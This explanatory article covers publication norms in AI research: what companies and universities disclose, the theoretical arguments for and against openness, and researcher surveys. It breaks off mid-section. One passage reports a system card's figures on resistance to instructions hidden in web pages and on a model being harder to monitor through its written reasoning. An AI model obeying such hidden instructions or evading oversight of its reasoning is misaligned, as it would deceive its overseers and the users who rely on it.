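# Publication norms in AI research: what companies and universities publish, and who can use it

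## How AI research is made public and what a reader needs to use it

Publication norms in AI research are the shared expectations about what researchers make public, when, where and in how much detail. University computer science has long had a norm of close to full disclosure. Researchers describe a method well enough for a stranger to repeat it, and in recent years they have often posted their code too. In the 2010s companies such as Google and Facebook hired many of these researchers and adopted the same norm. Several AI companies have since narrowed what they publish. Because companies train most frontier models (the most capable at a given time), their choices about what to publish affect who else can build such systems and who can check them.

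A company may treat capabilities research and safety research differently. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply, while safety research tries to find, measure or reduce harm from them. The two can overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), for instance, explains how the company forecast a large model's performance from much smaller ones. Such forecasts make big training runs easier to plan, and OpenAI argues that they also improve decisions about safety. Methods and capabilities from either kind of research can spread from those who had them first to others, a process called diffusion.

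### The channels

The oldest channel is the journal. An editor sends a manuscript to two or three experts, they ask for changes, and the exchange can take from a few months to well over a year. AI researchers mostly find that too slow, and their prestigious venues are peer-reviewed conferences, above all NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Authors submit a finished paper by a fixed deadline, several anonymous reviewers score it, the authors respond, and a committee accepts or rejects it. The decision comes around four months after the deadline, and a rejected paper commonly goes to the next conference. Reviewers judge the text and any accompanying code. They seldom rerun the experiments and could not do so for a very large model.

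A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review. In AI, preprints usually go on arXiv, a free online repository. Its moderators check that a submission looks like research and is filed under the right subject, but not that it is correct. Most papers appear within days of submission. Because so many AI researchers read papers at this stage, conference acceptance often gives formal approval to work the field already knows.

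A technical report is a developer's own account of a model, which no journal or conference has reviewed. It may be on arXiv and have an abstract and a bibliography like any other paper, but a reader can't judge the contents by the format. A system card is a developer's document on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and it usually includes little about how the developer trained the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long but covers the training data and process in less than one page.

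Company blog posts are shorter and closer to advertising. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the launch post for the next version, covers what the models can do, who may use them and what they cost. The price is $8 per million input tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

Developers can also publish a model's code and weights. The code is the program that trains or runs the model. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them has the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all.

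### The same steps in a university and in a company

A professor can post a result as soon as they think it is ready, provided the co-authors agree and no funder, patent application or ethics board prevents it. At a company, a manager has to approve publication, and lawyers or communications staff may also have a say. Companies have tightened these rules since 2019. The papers a company publishes are a selected sample of its research, and because outsiders rarely learn which papers failed internal review, they can't tell exactly how representative that sample is.

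Academic and industrial researchers also gain different things from publishing. Students need publications to graduate, and professors need them to get jobs and grants. Industrial researchers are paid whether or not a paper comes out. Publishing still builds their reputation outside the company, but the company has to see some benefit of its own before it gives the method away. Many papers have authors from both settings. A company paper is one with at least one author employed by a company, though some studies define it differently.

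Conference papers and company documents differ most in how they are checked. Companies do submit papers to conferences, where reviewers treat them like any other submission. For technical reports and system cards, the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them and writes up the results. Outside testers take part at the developer's invitation. The developer also issues any corrections. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, opens with a change log, where an entry from 22 September records new values for a set of health evaluations that OpenAI had first run with a wrong configuration.

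Companies time publication to product launches. OpenAI published that card on the day it released the model. Peer review could hardly keep up with this schedule. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September 2026, and the company announced Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, on 9 November. If Anthropic had submitted the card to a conference, reviewers would probably still have been working on it when Fable 5.2 arrived. Companies can also delay publication on purpose. An embargo is a fixed delay between finishing a piece of research and having permission to publish it. In a staged release, a developer makes a model or method public in steps and watches for harm in between.

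### Why companies copied the universities, and why they stopped

Around 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition competitions, most of the people who knew how to train them worked in universities. They had built their careers on papers and wanted to keep publishing, so companies recruited them partly by letting them do so. Facebook set up its AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who kept his professorship at New York University. Apple had a reputation for secrecy, but in late 2016 its new research director announced at the NeurIPS conference that Apple's researchers could publish.

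Publishing also improved a company's reputation with customers and investors as well as recruits, and it brought in ideas from outside. Google gave away Tensor2Tensor, the software library its researchers had used to build the Transformer, a neural network design that now underlies nearly all language models. Researchers outside Google then did some of the tuning and published their results, which Google could read for free. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) reports experiments on English-to-Czech translation that used about four years of GPU time (a GPU is the chip that does most AI computing). The experiments showed, among other things, that larger batches of training text improved the translations as well as the speed.

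These reasons to publish weakened once the models became products. A method that improves a chatbot is worth money to a rival, and when OpenAI explained in 2023 why it was withholding the details of GPT-4, it named "the competitive landscape" before safety. It is harder to document that the other motives weakened. Outsiders presumably have less to teach a company about training runs that only a few companies can afford, and the gap in computing power has widened since the 2010s. A company that offers very high pay and the largest computers may also no longer need to let researchers publish in order to attract them. Both explanations are plausible, but OpenAI gave neither as a reason.

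### From news to weights

AI publications differ greatly in how much they help a reader use the research. The least a publication can provide is the news that something works. Even that is useful, because research money goes largely into ideas that fail, and a laboratory that knows a goal is reachable can spend on it with more confidence. A description of the method leaves fewer approaches to try. Code shows the many small choices that a description omits. Training data lets the reader repeat the training and examine what the model learned from. With the weights, the reader can use the model without training it.

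Many developers release a model's weights but not its training data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 requirements about pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The 27 open-weight releases met 5.19 requirements on average, while the 14 that the researchers classed as open-source or reproducible met 16.07. Part of this difference arises because access to code and data counted toward both the classification and the score. Still, none of the 27 open-weight releases gave access to its training code or to data from which others could rebuild the training set.

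Some developers release nearly everything. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists saved copies of the model (checkpoints) from every major training stage, along with the training settings, code, data mixtures and evaluation protocols. The appendix to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives token counts for each source of training text and how many times the model went through it, including sources the team considered but left out.

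When a company sells access to a closed model, others can learn from the model even if the company publishes nothing about its method. They can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anyone with an account can collect those outputs, though the company's terms may forbid using them this way.

### Being allowed to read and being able to act

Anyone with an internet connection may read an arXiv paper. Acting on it takes computing and skill, and the amounts vary enormously. The usual measure of the computing is training compute, the number of calculations that go into training a model. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, estimated theirs with a simple product:

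training compute = training time × number of GPUs × calculations per second per GPU

The larger model in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for 3.5 days, or about 302,000 seconds, on eight GPUs. At the paper's estimate of 9.5 trillion calculations per second for each GPU, training took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ calculations.

*Search From the Start* (2026), a modest experiment by that year's standards, tested a new way of pretraining on models of up to 3.3 billion parameters. Its largest single run took 2.35 × 10²¹ calculations, about a hundred times as many as the large Transformer. The main runs took 2,240 GPU-hours on 16 Nvidia B200 GPUs, or under six days if all 16 ran together. That total excludes annotation and side experiments. A well-equipped university group could do this, though many groups have less hardware.

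Skill is harder to measure. The experiments behind *Training Tips* used four GPU-years to learn how to apply a method that was already public, with its code available. Some of what an experienced team knows never appears in a paper, such as what a failing run looks like in its first hours. Companies have more of this knowledge about very large runs because they do more of them.

### Four documents

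Four documents from 2017 to 2026 show how much being able to read about a model can differ from being able to act on what you read. Three were mentioned earlier: the Transformer paper, the GPT-4 report and the GPT-6 Astra card, which describes a closed model that OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. The fourth presents DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, open-weight models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026). The GPT-6 Astra column below is based on the card's section on data and training.

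| | Vaswani and colleagues, Transformer | OpenAI, GPT-4 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek, V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 65 million and 213 million | withheld | not stated | 284 billion and 1.6 trillion |
| Training effort | 8 GPUs for 12 hours or 3.5 days | withheld | not stated | 32 and 33 trillion tokens |
| Training data | public translation sets, named | public and licensed, no detail | "diverse datasets" | broad categories |
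| Training code | linked | no | no | no |
| Weights | not in the paper | no | no | downloadable |

The Transformer paper gave enough detail for a university group to reproduce the whole result, and groups soon did. The data were standard public sets, with 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German and 36 million for English to French. Vaswani and colleagues gave the layer sizes, the learning rate formula and the number of training steps, and tabulated how changes to the design affected the result. Their smaller model scored 27.3 on English to German in BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations (higher is better). In *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* (2018), other researchers used an open toolkit to train a Transformer with the same layer dimensions on a single GTX 1080, a gaming graphics card. Their model scored 26.37, about a point lower but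 close enough for research.

Researchers with more computing power could get better results from the same paper. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) trained the large version on 16 machines in 85 minutes and scored 29.3, compared with 28.4 for the original. It used a somewhat different training set, so the hardware may not account for all of the gain. Everyone could read the same text in 2018, but a group with one gaming card could not try several ideas in a working day, as the group with 16 machines could.

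OpenAI's GPT-4 report is longer than the Transformer paper but lets readers do far less. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer-style model trained to predict the next token and then trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of its answers. It withheld the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it would give more technical details to some third parties who could advise on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

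No university could have rebuilt GPT-4 from what OpenAI published about it. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which came out the same month, complained that almost all the details needed to understand the architecture were missing. It could only speculate that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

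To forecast GPT-4's final prediction error, OpenAI fitted a curve, L(C) = aCᵇ + c, to smaller models, where C is training compute, L is the model's final prediction error, and a, b and c are constants set by the fit. The forecast was accurate even though the smaller models used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A university group can fit the same curve to its own small models, but it cannot check OpenAI's result because the company measured the error on its internal code and rescaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1. The group learns only the shape of the curve and that such forecasts hold over a very wide range. OpenAI did release the software it used for running benchmarks, so outsiders could test GPT-4 through the paid service.

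*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) judges OpenAI's report more favorably, crediting it with setting a precedent by presenting benchmark results, safety disclosures and known weaknesses together. That seems fair, but this information is for people who want to use or regulate a model, and someone who wants to build one needs other information.

System cards leave out much more about how models are trained. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra learned from diverse datasets, filtered partly to reduce personal information, and that reinforcement learning taught it to reason before answering, all of which is true of many models. Anthropic's September card gives a little more detail, including the name of the company's web crawler and a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, but not enough for anyone to repeat the training. Readers have stopped expecting more. Mowshowitz (2026), for example, headed the part on training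 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, "The Usual Model Training Summary". Separately, the EU's AI Act requires OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the types and quantities of training data.

The safety results in the GPT-6 Astra card are much richer, but a university group could repeat few of them. OpenAI built one set of tests from difficult conversations with its users and ran them on the model without the surrounding safeguards. Outsiders have neither the conversations nor that version of the model, so they can only read the results. OpenAI reports that resistance to instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and that it had trained the model against an automated attacker. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the previous model.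 A group could look for both effects in an open-weight model, where it controls the conditions, but this would be a new experiment, and a different result would not show that OpenAI was wrong.

DeepSeek does nearly the opposite. Its report gives the number of layers (61 in the Pro model), the learning rates, the batch sizes and the schedule for lengthening the training texts. It also describes sudden jumps in the training error that rewinding the run did not permanently fix, and two remedies that worked, though DeepSeek admits it does not fully understand why. Papers often omit this sort of practical knowledge. DeepSeek describes its data only briefly, as mathematics, code, web pages, long documents and "other high-quality categories". Islam and Zaman gave V4-Flash 3 points out of 24. The low score is consistent with the engineering detail, because 15 of their 24 requirements concern where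 the data came from, how the developer processed it and what it contains.

A university group could not retrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro because it lacks the data and the computing power. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters used per token times the number of tokens. The Pro model uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 10²⁵ calculations. The 16 GPUs in *Search From the Start* would need about 25 years to do that many, and they also lack the memory to train the model. The smaller Flash model would take them more than six years.

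One server with eight of the largest current GPUs can run DeepSeek's finished Pro model. The model needs upwards of 800 gigabytes of memory, given that DeepSeek stores most of the weights at four bits each. The Flash model needs about a sixth of that. A group with such a server can run the model offline, test it without the developer's permission, study its internal activity, and remove or add safeguards. DeepSeek estimates that its best model is three to six months behind the frontier on reasoning.

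Research on smaller models needs only modest hardware. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026), a study of how language models represent words internally, used published checkpoints of two open models with three and seven billion parameters. Every run fitted on a single consumer graphics card, and the whole project took about 500 GPU-hours. The study relied on checkpoints saved partway through training, which many developers of open-weight models do not release.

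## Arguments for publishing and for holding back, and what researchers say

Anyone with the hardware and skill can use a published method, whether they are a university group, a rival company or a criminal. Most arguments over publication norms are about who gains most from publication and how soon they would have had the method anyway. The main theoretical texts appeared between 2017 and 2020, before OpenAI and others stopped describing how they train their largest models.

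### Faster progress now, a closer race later

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, asked in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) what would happen if AI developers became somewhat more open than they already were. He knew of no earlier academic work on the question. He used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific ideas. He considered openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately because he expected its effects to differ.

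In the short run, giving algorithms away spreads current techniques at very little cost, because any number of people can use an algorithm at once. Bostrom expected only a small gain, since so much was already public.

Openness can reduce the incentive to fund new research, so over a period long enough for that research to pay off, the effect of openness on AI progress depends on who is open. If a law or a strong norm made every developer publish, companies would earn less from their ideas and might invest less in finding new ones. Bostrom could not say whether progress would speed up or slow down in that case. If a single laboratory published more than was profitable, the others would get its ideas and keep most of their reasons to invest. He thought this would probably speed up progress, especially if the laboratory worked on theory or better processes rather than a product that competed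 with commercial ones. But he also cited an economic model in which a philanthropist who gives research away can discourage so much commercial research that growth falls. He judged faster AI progress over these periods to be good on balance because the economic benefits would be so broad, though his concerns included military uses, social control and failures of complex automated systems.

Bostrom's long-run analysis, which is about AI at or above human level, is much less favorable to open methods. Such AI raises a control problem, which is how to make it do what its designers intend, and a political problem, which is how to get the people who hold it to use it for the common good. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race between them becomes closer. Suppose the leading team has a working system but needs six more months to build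 and test its controls. It can wait if it is a year ahead, but if several rivals are only a few weeks behind, waiting means giving up the lead, perhaps to a team that will skip the controls. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will skip them. A close race also puts teams at a disadvantage if their safety measures reduce performance. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

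A closer race makes it less likely that one small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI, and Bostrom counted it in favor of openness. But Bostrom also thought that many independent holders of very powerful technology would find it hard to coordinate, and that if attack took far fewer resources than defense, one of them would eventually attack. Judging by existential risk, the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover, he concluded that a closer race was probably bad for both problems. People who care mostly about those alive today may disagree. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so if advanced AI could greatly extend lives, a delay would mean that more people alive today die before they can benefit.

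Bostrom thought openness about safety techniques was "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. A developer soon finds out if its system performs badly, but it can wrongly believe for a long time that the system is safe. Outsiders can correct that optimism, and they may be more willing than insiders to work on safety, because everyone benefits from it and no company can capture the whole reward. But Bostrom added that researchers would probably share safety work fairly freely in any case, so a general increase in openness might speed up capabilities research more than safety research and leave less time to solve the control problem.

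Bostrom also mostly favored developers being open about their goals, but he was more cautious about openness on capabilities. If governments and the public know what AI can do and what is coming, they can prepare, but rivals may also race harder. Developers can share this information without publishing their code, and a system card comes close to the combination Bostrom preferred.

Bostrom also considered a laboratory that publishes openly at first and stops later. If the dangerous kind of AI is far off, whatever the laboratory publishes now will have spread widely by then anyway, so early openness adds little risk. But a laboratory that can stop whenever it likes has not committed to staying open, so its rivals have no reason to expect a share of the benefits. Several companies later followed roughly this path, although commercial pressure seems to have mattered at least as much as the control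 problem.

These arguments are based on reasoning about mechanisms, without measurements, and Bostrom calls his own conclusions tentative. The claim that open methods lead to more competitors looks weaker than it did in 2017, because few readers of DeepSeek's V4 report have the computing power to repeat the training it describes. Open methods may still narrow the gap between the few companies that do, and this could be enough to cause the trouble Bostrom describes. But they would do much less to prevent a small group from controlling the technology.

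### When a paper helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether publishing research that people could misuse leads to more or less harm from misuse. The paper largely sets aside accidents and does not count the general benefits of science, so research might still be worth publishing even if doing so increases harm from misuse.

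Shevlane and Dafoe begin with what they call counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from one another. Researchers often add that some other group will publish the same thing soon. Shevlane and Dafoe don't accept this as a reason, because every group could say it. They think each group should ask which decision it would want the whole field to make. That is a good way to design a norm, but it helps less when a laboratory is deciding alone. If its competitors are about to publish, a laboratory that holds back loses the credit and delays the harm by only a few weeks.

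To use published research, attackers also have to notice it and understand it, and they may need equipment, money or know-how that the paper doesn't supply. Sometimes they can use research meant for defense. For example, a forger can learn what to avoid from a description of a system that detects fake text. Shevlane and Dafoe call this transferability, and it can also let defenders use research on attacks.

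Publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls within it depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific idea is most useful to very capable groups that had come close to finding it. Code matters more to less skilled people, since a strong team can write its own from the paper. Model weights are most useful to people who could not afford to train the model.

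Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one attackers will find. If there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, defenders probably know about it already. Publication can also help by getting more people to work on a solution.

But publishing helps defenders only if there is a solution to find. The weakness may be too basic to remove, the attack may be impossible to detect, or it may overwhelm any defense. For example, a published design for a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb without helping its neighbor build a better bunker.

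Even when a solution exists, it has to reach the people who need it. A website's owner can fix a flaw for all users by changing the code once, but a flaw in locks has to be fixed in each building. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems and lose their convenience. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but publishing flaws was normal in computer security, the field he came from.

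AI researchers also borrowed many of their arguments from computer security, notably in the 2019 dispute over OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2. People who find a flaw in software usually warn its maker, wait for a repair and then publish. This works because a repair often takes only weeks, removes the flaw completely and installs automatically over the internet. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret does less to protect users.

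Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the same rule suits AI, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had recently used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and can't be fixed with a software update. Telling everyone to distrust what they hear would make them doubt genuine calls too.

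Automatic detection is the usual answer to faked text and voices, but it has limits. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to learn how to detect such text. When the team removed the articles that its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector first trained on many of them. A forger with a copy of the detector could filter articles the same way. For faked voices, even an accurate detector might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people.

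The effect of publishing also depends on who the defenders are. The main defender of a social network is the company that runs it, and a company such as Facebook employs many AI researchers who could make the discovery themselves. Such a company learns little from publication, while less capable attackers may learn a lot.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it in "a significant fraction of cases", and that this happens more often than with computer security research. They do not estimate the fraction. Their argument is strongest for impersonation and disinformation, which supply most of their examples. When people use AI to find software flaws, defenders can write and distribute a fix, so much of the case for the older rule of warning first and publishing later applies again.

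### How the rediscovery date changes the answer

In an invented example, a laboratory finishes a method at month 0. Attackers need two months to use the method once they have it, and defenders need five months to guard against it once they know about it. If the laboratory publishes immediately, attacks can start at month 2 but the defense is not ready until month 5, which leaves three months of exposure. If it tells defenders privately at month 0 and publishes at month 5, the defense is ready two months before any reader can attack.

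The private warning works less well if attackers find the method on their own. If they rediscover it at month *r*, they can attack from month *r* + 2, and the exposure in months is

5 − (*r* + 2) = 3 − *r*

or zero if *r* is 3 or more. Rediscovery at month 1 therefore leaves two months of exposure, and rediscovery at month 3 leaves none.

The table also shows two less careful ways of holding back. In one, the laboratory tells so few defenders that they need seven months instead of five, and it publishes at month 7. In the other, it tells nobody and never publishes, so the defenders start work only when the attacks begin.

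| Attackers rediscover the method | Publish at once | Tell defenders, publish at month 5 | Tell a few defenders, publish at month 7 | Tell nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at month 0 | 3 months exposed | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| at month 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| at month 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| at month 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| at month 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| never | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Telling defenders first is never worse than publishing at once, as long as they work equally fast in private. If secrecy slows them to seven months, immediate publication is better whenever attackers rediscover the method before month 2. Supporters of openness often expect secrecy to slow defenders, because a public problem attracts more people to solve it. A leak has the same effect as early rediscovery, and it becomes more likely as the laboratory tells more defenders.

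The risk of telling nobody depends on how likely attackers are to find the method themselves. If they have a 50% chance, the expected exposure is 2.5 months, slightly less than with immediate publication. At 60%, the two are equal. Telling the defenders is at least as good as telling nobody in every row, so a laboratory that keeps a dangerous method to itself needs some other reason.

Real attackers differ in ability. An intelligence agency might rediscover the method in a month, while most fraudsters never would. The private warning would then leave the public exposed to the agency for two months but protect it completely from those fraudsters. Critics of secrecy tend to focus on attackers like the agency, but Shevlane and Dafoe object to judging a policy by the most capable attackers alone, because many others have less talent and computing power.

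The example also assumes that the defenders succeed. If there is no defense, exposure starts two months after attackers get the method and doesn't end, so holding back can only postpone it. The value of that delay depends on how long others take to rediscover the method, which could be weeks or decades, and the laboratory has to decide without knowing.

### Beliefs behind the disagreement

Many people want research to be both open and careful. The Montréal Declaration, a 2018 statement of principles for responsible AI, says that AI research should stay open to all, but that restricting access is prudent when misuse is likely and would endanger public health or safety. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, use this conflict to ask why reasonable researchers disagree. They suspect that the disagreement comes less from basic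 values than from beliefs about risk, whether restriction works and what the future will need.

Two people can agree completely about how dangerous a method is and still disagree about publishing it, because they worry about different risks. Someone who worries mainly about misuse, such as fraud or attacks, will want more restriction, while someone who worries that a few rich companies and countries will control AI will want less.

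People also disagree about whether holding back achieves anything, because if a technology is attractive enough, another group will probably build and release it. A delay can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time. In the example above, they would have to finish before month *r* + 2. The disagreement is partly factual, so a record of how long past methods took to spread could narrow it.

The remaining disagreement was about whether much more dangerous systems would arrive soon. If so, it made sense to start practicing with publication rules in 2019, even if the models at that time were fairly harmless. This disagreement is now largely settled, because AI systems became far more capable within a few years.

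Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that researchers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing, because they can vary what they release, when they release it and who receives it. Most already do, often for practical or commercial reasons, and few publish everything a stranger would need to run their system. AI lacked an agreed procedure for these decisions, whereas biology has specialist bodies that classify microorganisms by risk, and computer security has organizations that handle the disclosure of serious flaws. Google said in 2019 that it reviewed its research for possible abuse before sharing it, but such a review is not independent. Whittlestone and Ovadya wanted established institutions partly so that laboratories could not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for withholding their advances.

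### Open by default

The best argument for making openness the default is that it doesn't depend on anyone's good judgement or good faith. A company that decides case by case what is too dangerous to publish also profits from keeping secrets, and outsiders can't tell whether danger or profit decided a case. If publication is the rule, the company has to justify each exception. Openness also lets people with no stake in a model look for its faults. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting that Columbia University organized with Mozilla, adds that safety depends at least as much on the system around a model as on the model itself. On this view, many organizations need to work on safety, and they need open models and tools to do it.

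The standard reply is that a company can later release something it has held back, but it can't recall a method that thousands of people have copied. *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay the Future of Life Institute carried in the mid-2010s, argues that when everything is public, the least careful person determines how soon a technology is used. It gives the example of two invented scientists. Dr. Good works out how to build a superintelligence and puts her findings online, but waits to use it until she has tested it. Dr. Amoral downloads her findings and switches his machine on without waiting.

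Someone willing to misuse published training methods would still need a supercomputer, and very few people have one large enough to train a frontier model. This weakens the objection to publishing training methods, but it hardly affects the objection to publishing weights, because using them takes far less computing power.

Openness may not spread power as widely as its supporters hope. Participants in the workshop behind *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) stressed that access to computing, tools and shared resources affects who can build, evaluate and contest open systems. Even *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) concedes that openly released models are often less safe than closed ones, and that when volunteers contribute tests, tools and datasets, much of the value goes to companies that keep their own models closed.

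### Publish safety, hold back capabilities

Many people in AI safety prefer to publish some AI research and withhold the rest. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. The obvious proposal is to publish safety research and keep capabilities research private, and the best case for it comes from Bostrom's analysis. Every developer could then use the best safety techniques, including developers who would never have invented them, and outsiders could point out mistakes. The leading developer would keep enough of a lead to slow down when it needed to.

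But much research belongs to both categories, including OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's performance and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Researchers interested in safety did much of the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which then made chatbots far more useful and easier to sell. A paper on how a safeguard works may also help someone get around it. Bostrom allowed for this when he added his condition about not revealing too much else, but in practice the company will usually decide how much is too much.

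Outsiders also can't check a safety paper's result about a closed model from the text alone. A company could give selected researchers private access to the model, which Bostrom's reasoning would support, but it would then be choosing its own examiners unless someone else ran the process.

The division still seems better than treating all research alike. It works well for findings such as a new way that models fail, because other developers can test their own systems for it and a rival learns little about training. But it is poorly suited to techniques that make a model both safer and more capable, which may be among the most valuable safety techniques because companies have a commercial reason to adopt them.

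### Keep methods secret for commercial advantage

The economic case for secrecy goes back to Joseph Schumpeter in the 1940s. Ideas cost much more to find than to copy, so if rivals can copy a new training method as soon as it works, the company that paid for the failed experiments can't recover their cost and may not pay for more. Temporary monopolies raise prices now but fund research that leads to better products later. Bostrom says that if openness slowed progress a lot, the loss would plausibly outweigh the gain from cheap access.

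He also gives several reasons why research might continue without secrecy. Copying takes time and effort, so the inventor has a head start even after publishing. Companies do original research partly to stay skilled enough to understand everyone else's. A company can also profit when an idea makes something it owns more valuable. For example, a mining company benefits from a new technique that lets it reach its own ore, even if competitors are free to use the technique elsewhere. Talented researchers want to publish and may go to employers that let them. Companies that share their research also avoid repeating one another's work.

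Large AI companies own assets that new methods make more valuable, including data centers and many customers. That should let them publish more than a small firm whose only asset is a clever idea. But the rivals they fear most have equally large data centers and can adopt a published method almost immediately. Bostrom found the economic literature inconclusive on the general question, and the theory doesn't settle it for AI either.

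When commercial secrecy reduces misuse, it does so by accident. A company protecting its profits will hide a harmless technique that halves its training costs, and may publish something dangerous that it can't sell. It also has no commercial reason to warn defenders. In the invented example, such a company would be in the last column of the table, where the public is exposed for five months if attackers find the method.

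### What researchers told surveys

The best-known survey on these questions, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, dates back to 2019. Between 16 September and 13 October that year, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) responded. Most of those contacted were drawn from the 2018 conferences, and the rest were a group from 2015 who had taken part in an earlier survey.

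In one survey, researchers were asked whether research institutions, including companies and universities, should practice pre-publication review, defined as a strong norm or policy of holding serious, informed discussions about the ethical implications of publishing. In total, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Support was higher among researchers who knew more about AI safety and among those who wanted the field to give it higher priority. The question was only about discussing papers before publication, so someone could agree and still expect nearly every paper to be published.

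Respondents also rated how freely researchers should share different parts of their work. Each saw three parts out of seven and chose among six answers, from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". A high-level description of the methods must be shared every time, according to 84%, but only 22% said this about the trained model. Respondents thought that researchers should almost always share their results and a detailed description of their methods. They mostly favored encouraging researchers to share code and training data over requiring it. At most about 225 people rated any one part, so these percentages have a sampling error of around five points either way.

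In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academic and industrial researchers' views on sharing, although a sample this small could miss a moderate gap. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work. Of the respondents, 91% were men. The sample may also underrepresent company researchers who work on products and rarely publish at these conferences. The survey took place during the argument over GPT-2, when few respondents could have foreseen the models or the secrecy of 2026.

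*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger survey from 2024. The researchers invited 99,516 people with AI papers on arXiv and analyzed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the number invited. The response rate they report, 7.6%, matches the number who started the survey. Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source, and most thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. The survey did not define "open source", so some respondents may have meant downloadable weights and others the code and data as well. About 77% worked in universities or research organizations, which may also have raised support for openness. The paper reports no question about pre-publication review, so it can't show whether the 59% from 2019 has risen or fallen.

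When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what worried them most about AI, malicious use came first with 10.6% of answers, and the concentration of power got 3.9%. This can be consistent with the support for open models, even though misuse is the main argument against them. Almost nine in ten respondents named something other than malicious use, and a person can fear misuse and still believe that openness helps defenders more. The survey did not ask anyone to choose between openness and preventing misuse.

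Researchers' support for openness also depends on what is made public. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a survey of 2,385 machine learning reviewers and authors. More than 80% supported publishing the reviews of accepted papers, but only 27.1% supported releasing rejected manuscripts.

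## Paper counts and the computing, money and people behind them

Estimates of companies' share of AI papers range from about a tenth to nearly half. Most of that spread comes from differences between studies in the publications covered and the definition of a company paper.

### One paper under five rules

A paper with four authors at a university and one at a company can be counted in several ways. If one company author is enough, it is a company paper. If each author carries an equal fraction, the company gets 0.2 of a paper and the university 0.8. Under a first-author rule, the whole paper goes to the employer of the first author, who in computer science has usually done most of the work. Under a last-author rule, it goes to the employer of the last author, who is often the head of the group. Under a funding-acknowledgement rule, it goes to whoever the authors thank for money, regardless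 of their employers. That could be a public research council or a different company.

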